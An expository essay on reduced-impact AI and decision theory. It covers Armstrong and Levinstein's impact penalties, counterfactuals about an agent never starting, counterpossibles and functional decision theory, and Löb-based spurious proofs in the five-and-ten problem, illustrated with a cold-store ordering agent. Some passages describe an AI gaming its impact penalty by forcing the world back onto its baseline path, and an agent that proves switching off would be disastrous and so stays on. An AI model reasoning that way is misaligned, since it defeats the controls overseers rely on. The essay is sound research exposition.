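Coarse-graining helps only if both distributions give some probability to the same cells. It fails for the number of crates, because the store never holds exactly 40 when the agent has added its 60. If the cells record only whether any stock is unspoiled, the divergence is finite, at about 8.5 bits. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other, bounded measures of divergence might work but leave the question open. The penalty R avoids the problem because a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

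Small differences between worlds can also grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, since any number of small events could have swung the election. Their measure can exclude this effect because it compares probabilities the AI can estimate in advance. *The mathematics of reduced impact* says the AI should estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. An AI might be sure that starting up will move a hurricane somewhere, but if it has no idea where, the probability of a hurricane in any particular place hardly changes.

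Commenters on that post disagreed about how much this helps. One argued that an AI penalized for its impact would use advanced technology to force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. Another replied that if a hurricane depends on many random events, changing one of them hardly affects the hurricane's probability. A third pointed out that some large effects are predictable. If the AI answers a mathematical question, it might foresee that its answer will lead to a new theorem, then new physics, then a new source of energy. The AI would still be penalized for these effects, because comparing probabilities removes the penalty only for effects it can't foresee.

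### When people notice the failure

In the never-activated world, people may notice that something very improbable has happened. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to question their probability estimates and probably try again. If the cold store's engineers successfully restart the machine on nine out of ten days when it fails to start and the grid is good, the evidential answer rises from 6.7 to about 15.7 crates, because it then includes some of the agent's own orders.

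*Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change* (Makinson, 2011) distinguishes supposing that an improbable event happened from discovering that it did. Someone who supposes it in order to explore its consequences has no reason to change their initial probabilities, but someone who discovers it may decide that those probabilities were wrong. The agent only supposes that the signal failed, while the engineers in the world it is modeling have seen it fail. So the agent has to keep its own model and predict that the engineers will doubt theirs.

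Armstrong's remedy is to send the signal through two stages. The first, Y, lets it through 99% of the time. The second, X, lets it through with probability 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. The engineers can't tell which stage blocked a signal, so they blame the first:

P(not-Y | not-Y or not-X) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, people who see the AI fail to start are 99.99% sure that the fault was at the first stage. The AI conditions on not-X as before, but the people in that world behave as if a one-in-a-hundred event had occurred. Such an event isn't strange enough to make them doubt their whole picture of reality, and it is common enough to plan for, so they might commit in advance to leaving the machine off for the day.

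This arrangement makes the machine fail to start about once every hundred attempts. It also depends on the engineers keeping their commitment and never finding out which stage failed. It doesn't remove shared causes, since a bad grid could still disable either stage.

For restarts, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*. The method replaces the agent's utility p with

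p′ = p − E(p | not-X)

where E(p | not-X) is the utility to expect if the agent never starts. Armstrong designed it for two agents that never meet, one valuing paperclips and the other staples. Each can make either one of the items it values or ten of the items the other values. Because they reason identically, they make the same choice, and both do better by making ten items for the other. With the new utility, the paperclip agent gets no credit for the ten paperclips, because the staple agent would have made them anyway. Each agent now scores about 0 for cooperating and 1 for working for itself, so the cooperation ends.

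The subtraction cancels benefits that arrive whether or not the agent starts. But a restart happens only if the first signal fails, so subtracting E(p | not-X) would put the restarted agent's crates into the baseline instead of removing them. The adaptation, which Armstrong and Levinstein leave to other work, would need a further step to handle this.

### A coherent message from a machine that is off

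Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* (2013) describes a harder problem for an agent that communicates. A comet is heading for Earth, and an AI has to supply the coordinates for a laser that could destroy the comet. Sending the coordinates will change the future, so Armstrong exempts the AI's message from the penalty. The AI compares a future in which it started and sent the message with one in which it never started but the same message went out.

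Something has to send the message in the second case. Armstrong suggests connecting the output wire to a noisy gas whose random fluctuations type out characters. The gas would be extremely unlikely to produce useful coordinates, but conditioning doesn't require the event to be probable.

Daniel Dewey pointed out that if a coherent message arrives after the start signal has failed, the sensible conclusion is that the AI started in some other way and wrote it. Conditioning on not-X and the message therefore no longer describes a world without the AI. Armstrong fixes this by specifying where the message came from, so that the AI conditions on the gas having typed those characters.

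Even a short message causes the problem. Suppose the chance that the AI started by another route is one in a trillion, and that the AI would then certainly have sent this message. Random typing produces a given 40-bit message, about five characters long, with a probability slightly below one in a trillion. For any longer message, the other route is a better explanation than random typing.

A commenter on the post doubted that specifying the gas is enough. Random noise has about a one in 10²⁴¹ chance of producing a particular 100-byte message. It seems more likely that aliens manipulated the gas as a prank, which is also consistent with the gas having typed the message. An AI that accepted such an explanation would measure its impact against a very odd world. The commenter suggested asking for answers one bit at a time, which would help with coordinates but be tedious for anything longer.

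Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest making the message less surprising by putting a second source of coherent messages in the box, such as a chatbot or a person, to take over if the AI doesn't start. The AI then has an incentive to imitate the chatbot exactly, so they suggest exempting a later announcement that the advice worked, rather than the message itself. If the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random choice replaces its pick when it is off, the best stock still has a one in a thousand chance of being picked, which is rare but can be explained by luck rather than aliens.

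### The agent already knows that it started

Everything so far uses the probabilities of someone who doesn't yet know whether the signal arrived. The agent doing the calculation does know. If it is certain, not-X has probability zero, so P(. | not-X) is undefined.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar problem with a scheme for aiming a laser at an asteroid. One AI, Alice, calculates the x-coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Each cares only about worlds in which the other never started. In those worlds the laser has only half its coordinates, so it will miss the asteroid and have little impact. The scheme works if the two AIs can't observe each other. But if Alice is a robot that can walk around and find Bob running, it has to act as if he were off despite what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein expect such a robot to come up with complicated explanations and behave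 in undefined ways. An agent that tries to suppose its own absence while observing itself at work has the same problem.

As Makinson notes, an agent that updates in the usual way can't solve this by never being completely certain. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's rule that only contradictions get probability zero would leave not-X a small positive probability, but the agent breaks this rule once it learns that the signal arrived. The signal's failure then gets probability zero even though it is not a contradiction.

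The agent could instead treat its evidence as slightly doubtful, so that it never becomes certain of X. The formula then works, but the agent is supposing that the signal failed even though it seems to be running. In the likeliest such worlds, the log is wrong or the agent started in some other way, and it may still order its 60 crates. The answer therefore doesn't describe what would happen if the agent never started.

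Easwaran argues that probabilities conditional on something already ruled out have no use in updating, testing hypotheses or making decisions. He compares them with the sentence "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did". We can make sense of that sentence because we might be wrong about Oswald, but it becomes hard to interpret if we imagine having ruled out his innocence completely. On this view, an agent that wants to condition on not-X must first stop taking X for granted.

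#### Using the probabilities from before activation

Armstrong and Levinstein use a prior distribution. *Reduced impact AI* makes this choice explicit by combining not-X with background knowledge about the world before anyone turned the AI on. The signal could still fail at that point, so the conditional probability exists, and in the store it gives 6.7 crates. Easwaran mentions a similar idea from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished a person's current beliefs from their standing commitments about which conclusions follow from which evidence. Those commitments can cover the case where the signal failed, even after the person learns that it didn't.

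The drawback is that the agent sets aside everything it has learned since it started, including things unrelated to its activation. Suppose it sees that the lights are on across town and concludes that the grid is good. If it adds this to its earlier knowledge and then conditions on not-X, it gets 40 crates, the same as with causal intervention, because the dead signal provides no further evidence about the grid. If it leaves the observation out, it still reports 6.7.

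The agent would do better to keep the observation about the lights and drop its own startup log. But to sort its evidence this way, it needs causal knowledge of which observations depend on its having started. An agent that uses conditioning therefore still needs at least part of a causal graph if it wants to use what it has learned since activation.

#### Banning anthropic reasoning

Anthropic reasoning treats one's own existence as an observer as evidence. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong says that he is "banning anthropic reasoning" so that the AI can consider situations in which it doesn't exist. He argues that the failure of a signal is a perfectly good physical situation, and that an AI that can simulate physics should be able to work out the consequences. When a commenter described an AI that might draw conclusions about X by watching its own output, Armstrong replied that this sounded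 like the reasoning he had banned. He said that without the ban, counterfactuals in which the AI doesn't exist would make no sense.

The agent would lose a lot of useful information if the ban applied to everything it thinks about. In a store where the grid is bad half the time and a bad grid always stops the signal, an agent that has started can be sure there is no blackout today. If it may not treat its own operation as evidence, it has to put the chance of a blackout at 50%. The loss is smaller in the crate example because the signal's arrival is only mild evidence about the grid.

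The ban is easier to defend as a rule about one calculation. In a later post, *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist*, Armstrong explains that when he writes of an AI "believing" something false, he means that its goals make it act as if the thing were true, not that it holds a false belief. Similarly, the agent could use its full knowledge to order crates and only its earlier knowledge to calculate the penalty. The ban then amounts to using the probabilities from before activation, and the agent again has to decide which of its later observations to leave out.

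#### Choosing policies without updating

An agent can also avoid the problem by choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and judging it by the probabilities from before activation. It doesn't revise the policy when it learns which situation it is in. When it compares policies, the signal still has probability 0.0005999 of failing, so nothing is undefined. Suppose the policy includes a sealed estimate of the stock the owner will find if the machine doesn't start. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 6.7 crates, and the agent has no reason to change it after starting.

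The drawback is that the agent cares about outcomes that it knows will not happen. For example, an insurance contract might cost one crate and deliver 2,000 crates to the store if the start signal fails. Before activation, the contract is worth about 1.2 crates on average, so a good policy includes buying it. An agent that has updated on its own activation will refuse because it knows that the contract will never pay out, while one that doesn't update will buy it anyway. The subtitle of Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017) describes trying to make such a sale after the event as "selling non-existence insurance too late".

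There is also a practical difficulty, because the agent can't commit to a policy until it has started, and by then it can know that the signal arrived. Its designers therefore have to build in the policy, or at least the habit of not updating, and choose the probabilities that go with it.

#### Taking conditional probability as basic

The remaining option is to reject the ratio formula as a definition. Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) that the formula isn't an adequate account of conditional probability, partly because genuine possibilities can have probability zero. In a well-known example that Makinson discusses, someone picks a point at random on the Earth's surface. The probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero, yet if it is on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere seems to be 1/2.

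Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed theories in which conditional probability comes first. They start with a function p(x, a), the probability of x given a, which can have a value even when a has probability zero. A product rule connects it with ordinary probability:

p(bad grid and not-X) = p(not-X) × p(bad grid, not-X)

If p(not-X) is zero, the left side is zero too, and the equation holds for any value of p(bad grid, not-X). That value could be 0.833, which gives 6.7 crates, or 0.001, which gives 39.96. Popper's axioms also allow some possible conditions with zero probability to behave like contradictions, meaning that every statement has probability 1 given those conditions. The agent can have a sensible view about its own absence, but it can't derive that view from the theory.

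Ordinary updating then destroys whatever view the agent had. Makinson explains that when an agent with a function of this kind learns b, its new probability for x given a is its old probability for x given both a and b. If it learns X and later supposes not-X, it is conditioning on the signal having both arrived and failed. The function then assigns probability 1 to everything, including both a blackout and the absence of one.

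Makinson notes that this kind of updating may be inappropriate for a theory meant to handle conditions that contradict what one already believes. Theories of belief revision first remove the beliefs that conflict with the new supposition, and then add the supposition. The agent would therefore remove X, along with whatever it believes only because of X, before supposing that the signal failed. This would return it to roughly the probabilities it had before it started.

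## What does it get if it supposes that its own program answers differently?

If the agent supposes that its own program orders nothing, it should expect no crates in the cold store. The forecaster simulated the same program, so her simulation would have shown no order, and she would have stocked nothing. Causal intervention gave 39.96 crates, and evidential conditioning gave about 6.7. The new answer takes one line to calculate, but it rests on an impossible supposition, and there is no generally accepted theory of what follows from it.

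### Why the result could not have been different

A program's result on a given input is fixed, as long as any random numbers it uses count as part of the input. If the store's program reads that five shelves are free and orders twelve crates for each, its result is 60 for the same reason that 5 × 12 is 60. A faulty machine might send a different order, but only by failing to carry out the program.

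"If my program had ordered nothing on this input" therefore begins a counterpossible, a conditional whose premise is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare it to supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336.

"If my program had never run" is an ordinary supposition by comparison. The agent knows it is false, but it could have been true. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives a similar example: "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished." We know that thinking has occurred, because we are doing it. But the universe could have stayed lifeless, and science would not have flourished then, so the sentence is false.

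The two suppositions also differ in what they imply about the forecaster's stock. Supposing that nobody ever ran the program doesn't determine what she would have stocked, whereas if the program ran and ordered nothing, she would have left the shelves bare. In the second case, the agent still exists, uses electricity and sends an order for zero crates. Supposing a different answer removes whatever depends on the agent's answer, which isn't quite the same as removing the agent.

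### Are all counterpossibles true?

On the standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, it is true that if the program had ordered nothing, the store would be empty. It is equally true that the store would hold a million crates. Williamson defends this verdict, and argues that it follows from modest assumptions:

1. Whether "if A, then C" is true depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make C true.
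2. If A is impossible, no possible world makes it true, so there is nothing to check, whatever C is.
3. All counterpossibles therefore have the same truth value.
4. "If A, then A" is always true, even when A is impossible.
5. So every counterpossible is true.

The usual test case, which comes from Daniel Nolan, concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the ancient problem of squaring the circle. This means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, and it is impossible. Now compare two sentences:

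- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared.

Most people reject the first sentence about Hobbes and accept the second. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto et al.) calls philosophers who think that some counterpossibles are false "nonvacuists", and those who, like Williamson, think that all of them are true "vacuists". Williamson accepts both sentences. He thinks we reject the first because we judge conditionals by a rule of thumb that sometimes fails. "Every unicorn is a fish" also sounds false at first, but logicians count it as true because there are no unicorns.

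Williamson adds that even if all counterpossibles are true, one can still be informative. Someone who wonders whether Plato and Socrates were the same man could learn that they weren't by hearing that, if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. This doesn't help an agent that is counting crates. It already knows that its program orders something, and if the conditional is true for every number of crates, the agent can't use it to work out which number to report.

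Lewis argued separately that a contradiction should imply everything inside a supposition, just as it does outside one. For example, the program's text and the rules of arithmetic give a result of 60. If the agent also supposes that the result is 0, it can deduce that 60 = 0. Dividing by 60 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any number n gives n = 0. It follows that the store holds no crates, 40 crates and a million crates all at once. To prevent this, nonvacuists must restrict deductions under an impossible supposition. Williamson thinks saving a few intuitions doesn't justify this restriction, because the simple rules work so well everywhere else.

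### Which impossible world is nearest?

Nonvacuists usually add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Nolan proposed that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world. This doesn't change ordinary counterfactuals, because the nearest world where the start signal fails is still a possible one. However, it doesn't rank the impossible worlds by closeness, which the agent needs. In one impossible world, the program orders nothing when the agent runs it but 60 crates when the forecaster simulates it, so the store holds 40 crates. In another, it orders nothing both times and the store is empty.

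Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno suggest that the closer of two impossible worlds is the one with fewer sentences that contradict the background facts relevant in the context. If the worlds tie, the closer one is the one that preserves more of the implications a speaker could work out by reasoning alone. Williamson doubts that counting sentences gives a useful measure when both worlds contain infinitely many. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* describes Brogaard and Salerno's account as one of the few attempts to fill in the details, and derives a counterintuitive result from it.

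The crates show another weakness. If the background facts include the forecaster's 40 crates, the world that keeps them is probably closer, because emptying the shelves contradicts more of those facts. To get an answer of 0, someone has to take her crates off the list and put the accuracy of her simulation on it. But that choice already decides whether her crates would still be there, which is the question the agent wanted to answer with the measure.

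Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, divide impossible worlds into two layers. They think that if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal. This supposition conflicts with the nature of gold but not with logic, so people who make it can still reason as usual. In their system, such worlds obey classical logic, and a statement and its negation can both be true only in the other layer.

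A program that returns 0 instead of 60 breaks no rule of the propositional logic Huang and Wen use, so it could go in the same layer as the strange gold. The agent could then draw ordinary inferences about the store without the supposition implying every statement. But their rules don't determine which worlds a supposition selects, and necessary truths that go beyond logic can fail in those worlds. The agent would still have to decide which other facts of arithmetic stay true when its program's result changes.

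### Setting the program's result

Yudkowsky and Soares build a theory of choice, functional decision theory, on suppositions of this kind. An agent using the theory regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the imagined scenarios as tools for making decisions, not as descriptions of other worlds, so an agent could use the theory even if Williamson is right about what English conditionals mean.

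The theory depends on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both depend on the same sum. If a scribe in Paris copies down what one of them shows, her note depends on the sum as well. Suppose both calculators are also pink. Their colors match only by coincidence, so if one had been green, the other would still be pink.

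A causal agent and a functional agent both use Pearl's do-operator, but on different nodes:

Causal: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a))

Functional: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(R = a))

Here V is the value of the outcome, Act is what the agent physically does, and R is the result of its decision function on its present input. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) also distinguishes the physical output of the agent's hardware from the logical output of its algorithm. The model now contains a node for the result of the calculation that uses the model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless, because an agent can refer to a number without knowing its value, just as one can write "6288 + 1048" before adding it up.

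In Newcomb's problem, setting R changes the prediction along with the action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and R is "take one box", the closed box is full with probability 0.99 and the agent expects $990,000. If R is "take both", it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, which is $11,000. A functional agent therefore takes one box.

For the cold store, the agent adds R to the earlier causal model, along with F, the number of crates that the forecaster stocks:

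- R = 60
- F = 40 if R is greater than 0, and otherwise F = 0
- A = RX
- N = (F + A)(1 − B)

With do(R=0), the forecaster stocks nothing and the agent adds nothing, so N is 0 whatever happens to the grid and the signal. With do(R=60), the expected stock is 0.999 × (40 + 60 × 0.9999), or about 99.89 crates. By this method, nearly 100 crates depend on the program's answer, while 59.94 depend on the start signal. The forecaster's crates make up almost all of the difference.

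Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors in her simulation weaken the dependence without removing it. If she misreads an empty order as a real one a tenth of the time, do(R=0) gives 0.1 × 39.96, or about 4 crates.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes functional decision theory as causal decision theory with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single action, and it uses logical instead of physical causation. The first change is enough for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor examines the agent's rule. The second matters when two agents who reason identically in separate rooms must each decide whether to cooperate.

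The same is true of the crates. If the forecaster copied her program from the owner's computer, the agent can draw an ordinary causal graph with arrows from that file to both her simulation and its own machine. It can then suppose that the file contained a program that orders nothing, which is possible and gives 0 crates. The agent needs the logical version if the forecaster devised the same ordering rule herself, because then no file or other physical event links her simulation to the agent's machine.

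### What else changes when the result changes?

The calculation for the crates was easy because the equations already specified what depends on R. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that someone gives the agent a graph of such dependencies. They would have liked to define an operator, true(φ), that takes a mathematical sentence φ and gives probabilities for the scenario where it is true. For example, it might give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false, but they say it isn't clear how to define such an operator. They call finding these graphs from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. Nobody can change the value of 5 × 12 in an experiment to see what depends on it, as an engineer can by disconnecting a wire.

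For the order to be empty, the agent has to give up at least one thing it knows:

| What the agent gives up | What happens | Expected unspoiled crates |
|---|---|---|
| That the machine follows its program | A fault sends an empty order, and the forecaster's crates stay | 39.96 |
| That the machine runs this program | The owner installed a program that orders nothing | 0 if the forecaster simulated the new program, 39.96 if she simulated the old one |
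| That 5 × 12 is 60 | Every calculation with this product changes, perhaps including the forecaster's | No definite answer |
| Only that this program returns 60 | Every run of the program orders nothing, but 5 × 12 is 60 everywhere else | 0 |

Functional decision theory needs the last row, which is also the hardest to make sense of because it supposes that every step of the program works normally and the result is still wrong.

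A commenter on Jessica Taylor's post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes two ways of handling such suppositions. One is to add the supposition to everything else the agent knows and design a form of reasoning that can tolerate the contradiction. The other, which the commenter associates with Pearl, is to delete or edit whatever conflicts with the supposition before reasoning begins. Different edits can give different answers, and the commenter is happy to leave the choice to the designer. That may be fine if the designer knows which row of the table she wants, but an agent that has to choose for itself needs some other guide, because the program's text and the rules of arithmetic give it no reason to prefer one row over another.

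Yudkowsky and Soares found that it doesn't help the agent to imagine that it used some other function to make its decision. The forecaster simulated the agent's actual program, so the agent would also have to imagine that simulations of that program behave like the substitute, which is the impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Agents also don't need to handle every counterpossible, only questions about what would change if their own function had a different output. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, and they stop supposing it is if they find a contradiction. An agent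 that has already worked out its order knows that the supposition is false and can derive the contradiction in a few lines.

### How similar must another program be?

Even if the agent knows how to change its own program's result, it has to decide which other programs' results change with it. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that its control over approximate models drops sharply as they become less correlated with it. They leave open how this would work.

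Small changes to the forecaster's method show why this question is hard to answer. Suppose she ran an exact copy of the program last week, but guessed that six shelves would be free today instead of five. Her copy returned 72. The program's output for six shelves is a different mathematical fact from its output for five, so supposing that only the output for five is different leaves her 40 crates in place. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses a policy, which gives an output for every possible input. If the agent supposes that its program never orders anything on any input, the answer is 0 again.

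She might instead have written her own program, which uses different steps but gives the same result on every input. The two programs then compute the same function, so a functional decision theorist would suppose that both answer differently. But if the programs differ on even one rare input, they compute different functions, and it seems odd that her crates should stop depending on the agent's answer because of an input that neither program will ever receive.

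The agent could treat dependence as a matter of degree, but it can't work out the degree from a rate of agreement alone. If the forecaster's model agrees with the program on 95 inputs out of 100, the agent could suppose that her result changes with probability 0.95, which gives 0.05 × 39.96, or about 2 crates. However, a note on her desk reading "it always orders something" might also be right for 95 inputs out of 100, and the note wouldn't change if today's result were different. As with the pink calculators, agreement doesn't establish dependence, so the agent would have to know why the forecaster's method agrees with its program.

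### Proofs and probabilities

An agent can avoid relying on a hand-specified graph by searching for proofs of statements of the form "if my program orders *a* crates, the store will hold *n*" and comparing the results. In the cold store, it could prove that if the program orders nothing, the forecaster's simulation shows no order, so she stocks nothing and the store is empty. It could do this from the program's text and a description of the forecaster, without anyone drawing arrows from R.

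This supposition causes trouble because in ordinary mathematical logic, "if A, then C" is true whenever A is false. Once the agent can prove that it will order 60 crates, it can also prove that if it orders nothing, the store will hold a million. Löb's theorem, a result about proofs that refer to provability, shows how such an agent can end up choosing the worse option, as in the five-and-ten problem. A standard fix, the chicken rule, makes the agent do the opposite of anything it proves it will do. A commenter under Taylor's post says that a problem called Troll Bridge defeats this rule, even for an agent with good probabilities for mathematical statements.

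Other researchers want to use those probabilities directly. The agent doesn't know the result until it finishes calculating, so before then it can give "my program orders nothing" a probability above zero and use the ordinary formula for conditional probability. Some supporters of functional decision theory hope to build an evidential version of the theory this way. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for mathematical sentences already known to be false. The agent can use the formula only until it works out its order, just as it could condition on a failed start signal only with its earlier probabilities.

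Conditioning also mixes evidence with effects, as it did with the start signal and the grid. Suppose the program orders nothing only if a long calculation from weather data predicts a heatwave. The agent has the data but hasn't finished the calculation. If it conditions on ordering nothing, it should expect a heatwave, although ordering crates doesn't affect the weather.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* described two partial attempts at a formal theory and concluded that no fully satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals existed. Eight years later, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* still listed something like a formal theory of logical causality among the things functional decision theory would need.

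### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Taylor argues in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that there may never be a satisfactory theory of them, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. Her example is a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. But the robot remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y. If it could have, there should be a possible world in which A outputs Y, and there isn't one.

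Her first alternative is "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before the robot acted, it didn't know what it would do. As far as it could tell, both actions were possible, and it could compare their consequences. Once it knows that it took X, the comparison is no longer useful. An agent in the cold store could reason this way before working out its order, and would conclude that an empty order goes with an empty store. If it asks afterwards, the question has no answer. Someone with a faster computer who already knows the order can't check the agent's reasoning either, because for them every conditional about an empty order is trivially true. Taylor calls this a kind of relativism and considers it the main problem with the view, which she held until shortly before writing the post.

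She now favours "policy-dependent source code". On this view, if the robot had taken Y after seeing its code, the code it saw would have been some other program, B, instead of A. The mistake in the original puzzle was to hold the code fixed while changing what the code does. This view also blocks the bad proofs, because they begin by assuming that the robot runs A.

For the crates, Taylor's proposal gives an expected stock of 0 without supposing anything impossible. If the agent had ordered nothing, the owner would have installed a different program, and the forecaster would have simulated that program and left the shelves empty. But this supposition changes the owner's decision a month ago, and she would have needed a reason to buy a program that orders nothing. If her reason was that she had already hired a clerk to order 60 crates, the expected stock would be 59.94. The proposal doesn't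 determine which program she would have chosen or why.

A commenter raised a similar objection. In the commenter's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which always gives a reward of 10, and going right, which gives 5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine having a program that goes right despite all its past evidence that left is better. The most likely world containing such a program might be very different from the actual one, with much higher rewards for going right. The agent might then keep going right occasionally to resemble the agent in that world. The commenter admitted to guessing how such an agent would reason.

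Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are stranger still. They require the agent to imagine that a program built to get the most reward does so by going right, when the agent can see that going left would get more. She finds it easier to imagine that the agent isn't purely trying to get the most reward. She accepts that her approach will have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat a choice as a sign of what sort of agent made it. She says the theory isn't worked out and claims only that it has a better chance of success because no contradiction blocks it.

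An agent that keeps its program fixed therefore has to reason about an impossibility. If it lets its program vary instead, it has to explain how it came to have a different one, and the explanation can change the number of crates.

### A world that the agent knows completely

So far, a failed start signal has seemed like an ordinary possibility, unlike a different result from the program. This contrast disappears if the world is deterministic and the agent knows everything about it. Let s be the complete state of the world last week, and let W be the laws of nature, written as a rule that turns a state into the history that follows. W(s) is then the result of a calculation, just as 60 is the result of the program's, and it includes the start signal arriving this morning. If the agent supposes that the signal failed but keeps W and s fixed, it supposes that this calculation has a different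 result, which is a counterpossible.

The agent can avoid the contradiction by changing s slightly, as Dorr would, or by allowing an exception to W in one relay, as Lewis would. Similarly, it can change its program's text or allow a fault in one of the program's steps. In both cases, the agent makes the supposition coherent by giving up something it knows, and it has to choose what.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the functional agent with a causal agent to answer critics who say that nobody can control the output of a fixed mathematical function. In a deterministic world, a causal agent can also really take only one action, and it decides by imagining that it takes others. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to the functional agent's suppositions applies equally to the causal agent's.

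This is a good reply to the charge that functional agents are deluded, but the causal theory still has a practical advantage. A causal agent has a method for working out what would happen if a signal were dead, and engineers can test its graph by disconnecting wires at other times. Nobody has a comparable way to test the arrows that lead from the program's result in a functional agent's graph.

An embedded agent is also smaller than its world, so it can't know all of s. As far as it can calculate from last week's state, the signal might have failed. But its own program may be short enough to read and run in full, so the agent is much more likely to reach a contradiction by supposing that its program answers differently than by supposing that the signal failed.

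## Can reasoning about one's own absence produce spurious counterfactuals?

Reasoning about one's own absence can produce spurious counterfactuals if that reasoning determines whether the agent will be absent. An agent that can switch itself off may prove that switching off would be a disaster, and stay on because of the proof. The conditional it proved is then true only because the agent never switches off. An agent that asks what the cold store would hold if the start signal had failed avoids this problem, because nothing it proves can change whether the signal arrived. It can still prove nonsense if it treats the question as a material conditional, because it knows the signal arrived, and a material conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent.

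A spurious counterfactual is a false conclusion about what would happen if an agent took some option, which the agent can derive only because it doesn't take that option. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and money is all it cares about. Demski and Garrabrant present the problem as two short programs that can refer to each other's text. The universe, U, pays out whatever the agent takes:

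- If A = 10, return 10.
- If A = 5, return 5.

The agent, A, looks for proofs about what its choices lead to:

- For a long time, look for a proof of some sentence "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)", with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10.
- If the search turns up a proof in which x is greater than y, return 5.
- Otherwise, return 10.

The arrow is the logical "if", which is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent's search for proofs goes on long enough, the agent takes the five. This is surprising because the five isn't better, so one would expect the agent to find no proof that it is and to take the ten.

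This happens because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a theory that is strong enough for arithmetic, and write □P for "the theory can prove P". The theorem concerns any sentence P for which the theory can prove □P → P, meaning that if P is provable, it is true. In every such case, the theory can prove P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

An article in the review Inference explains why this is surprising. If the theory's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so □P → P is true for every P. Yet the theory can prove these harmless statements only for sentences it can prove anyway.

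Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within the theory, to "if L is provable, then P". Logicians know how to construct such a sentence for any P. Assume that the theory proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable.
2. "If L is provable, then P" is then provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
3. The theory can also prove that L is provable. Together with line 2, this gives a proof of P.
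4. Since □P → P, P is true.
5. So if L is provable, then P. But this is L itself, so the theory has now proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and P follows from line 5.

In the banknote example, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". Its second half is the spurious counterfactual that taking the ten yields a utility of 0.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so the agent returns 5.
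3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument used only the text of the two programs, so the agent's theory can prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Line 2 assumes the search lasts long enough. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers agents that search for a long but finite time.

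Everything the agent has proved is true. It can also prove A = 10 → U = 10 from the universe's program, and this doesn't conflict with A = 10 → U = 0, because the agent never takes the ten. More thinking therefore won't reveal a mistake.

### Is the agent just badly designed?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, argues that an agent like this isn't trying to maximise anything, because its programmer hard-coded it to act on one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly. Their agent takes the five only if a proof triggers that action, and otherwise takes the ten by default.

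They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both bills are worth, then takes the bill worth more according to that proof. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If someone replaces the universe with a program that pays out the same amounts by a complicated route, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

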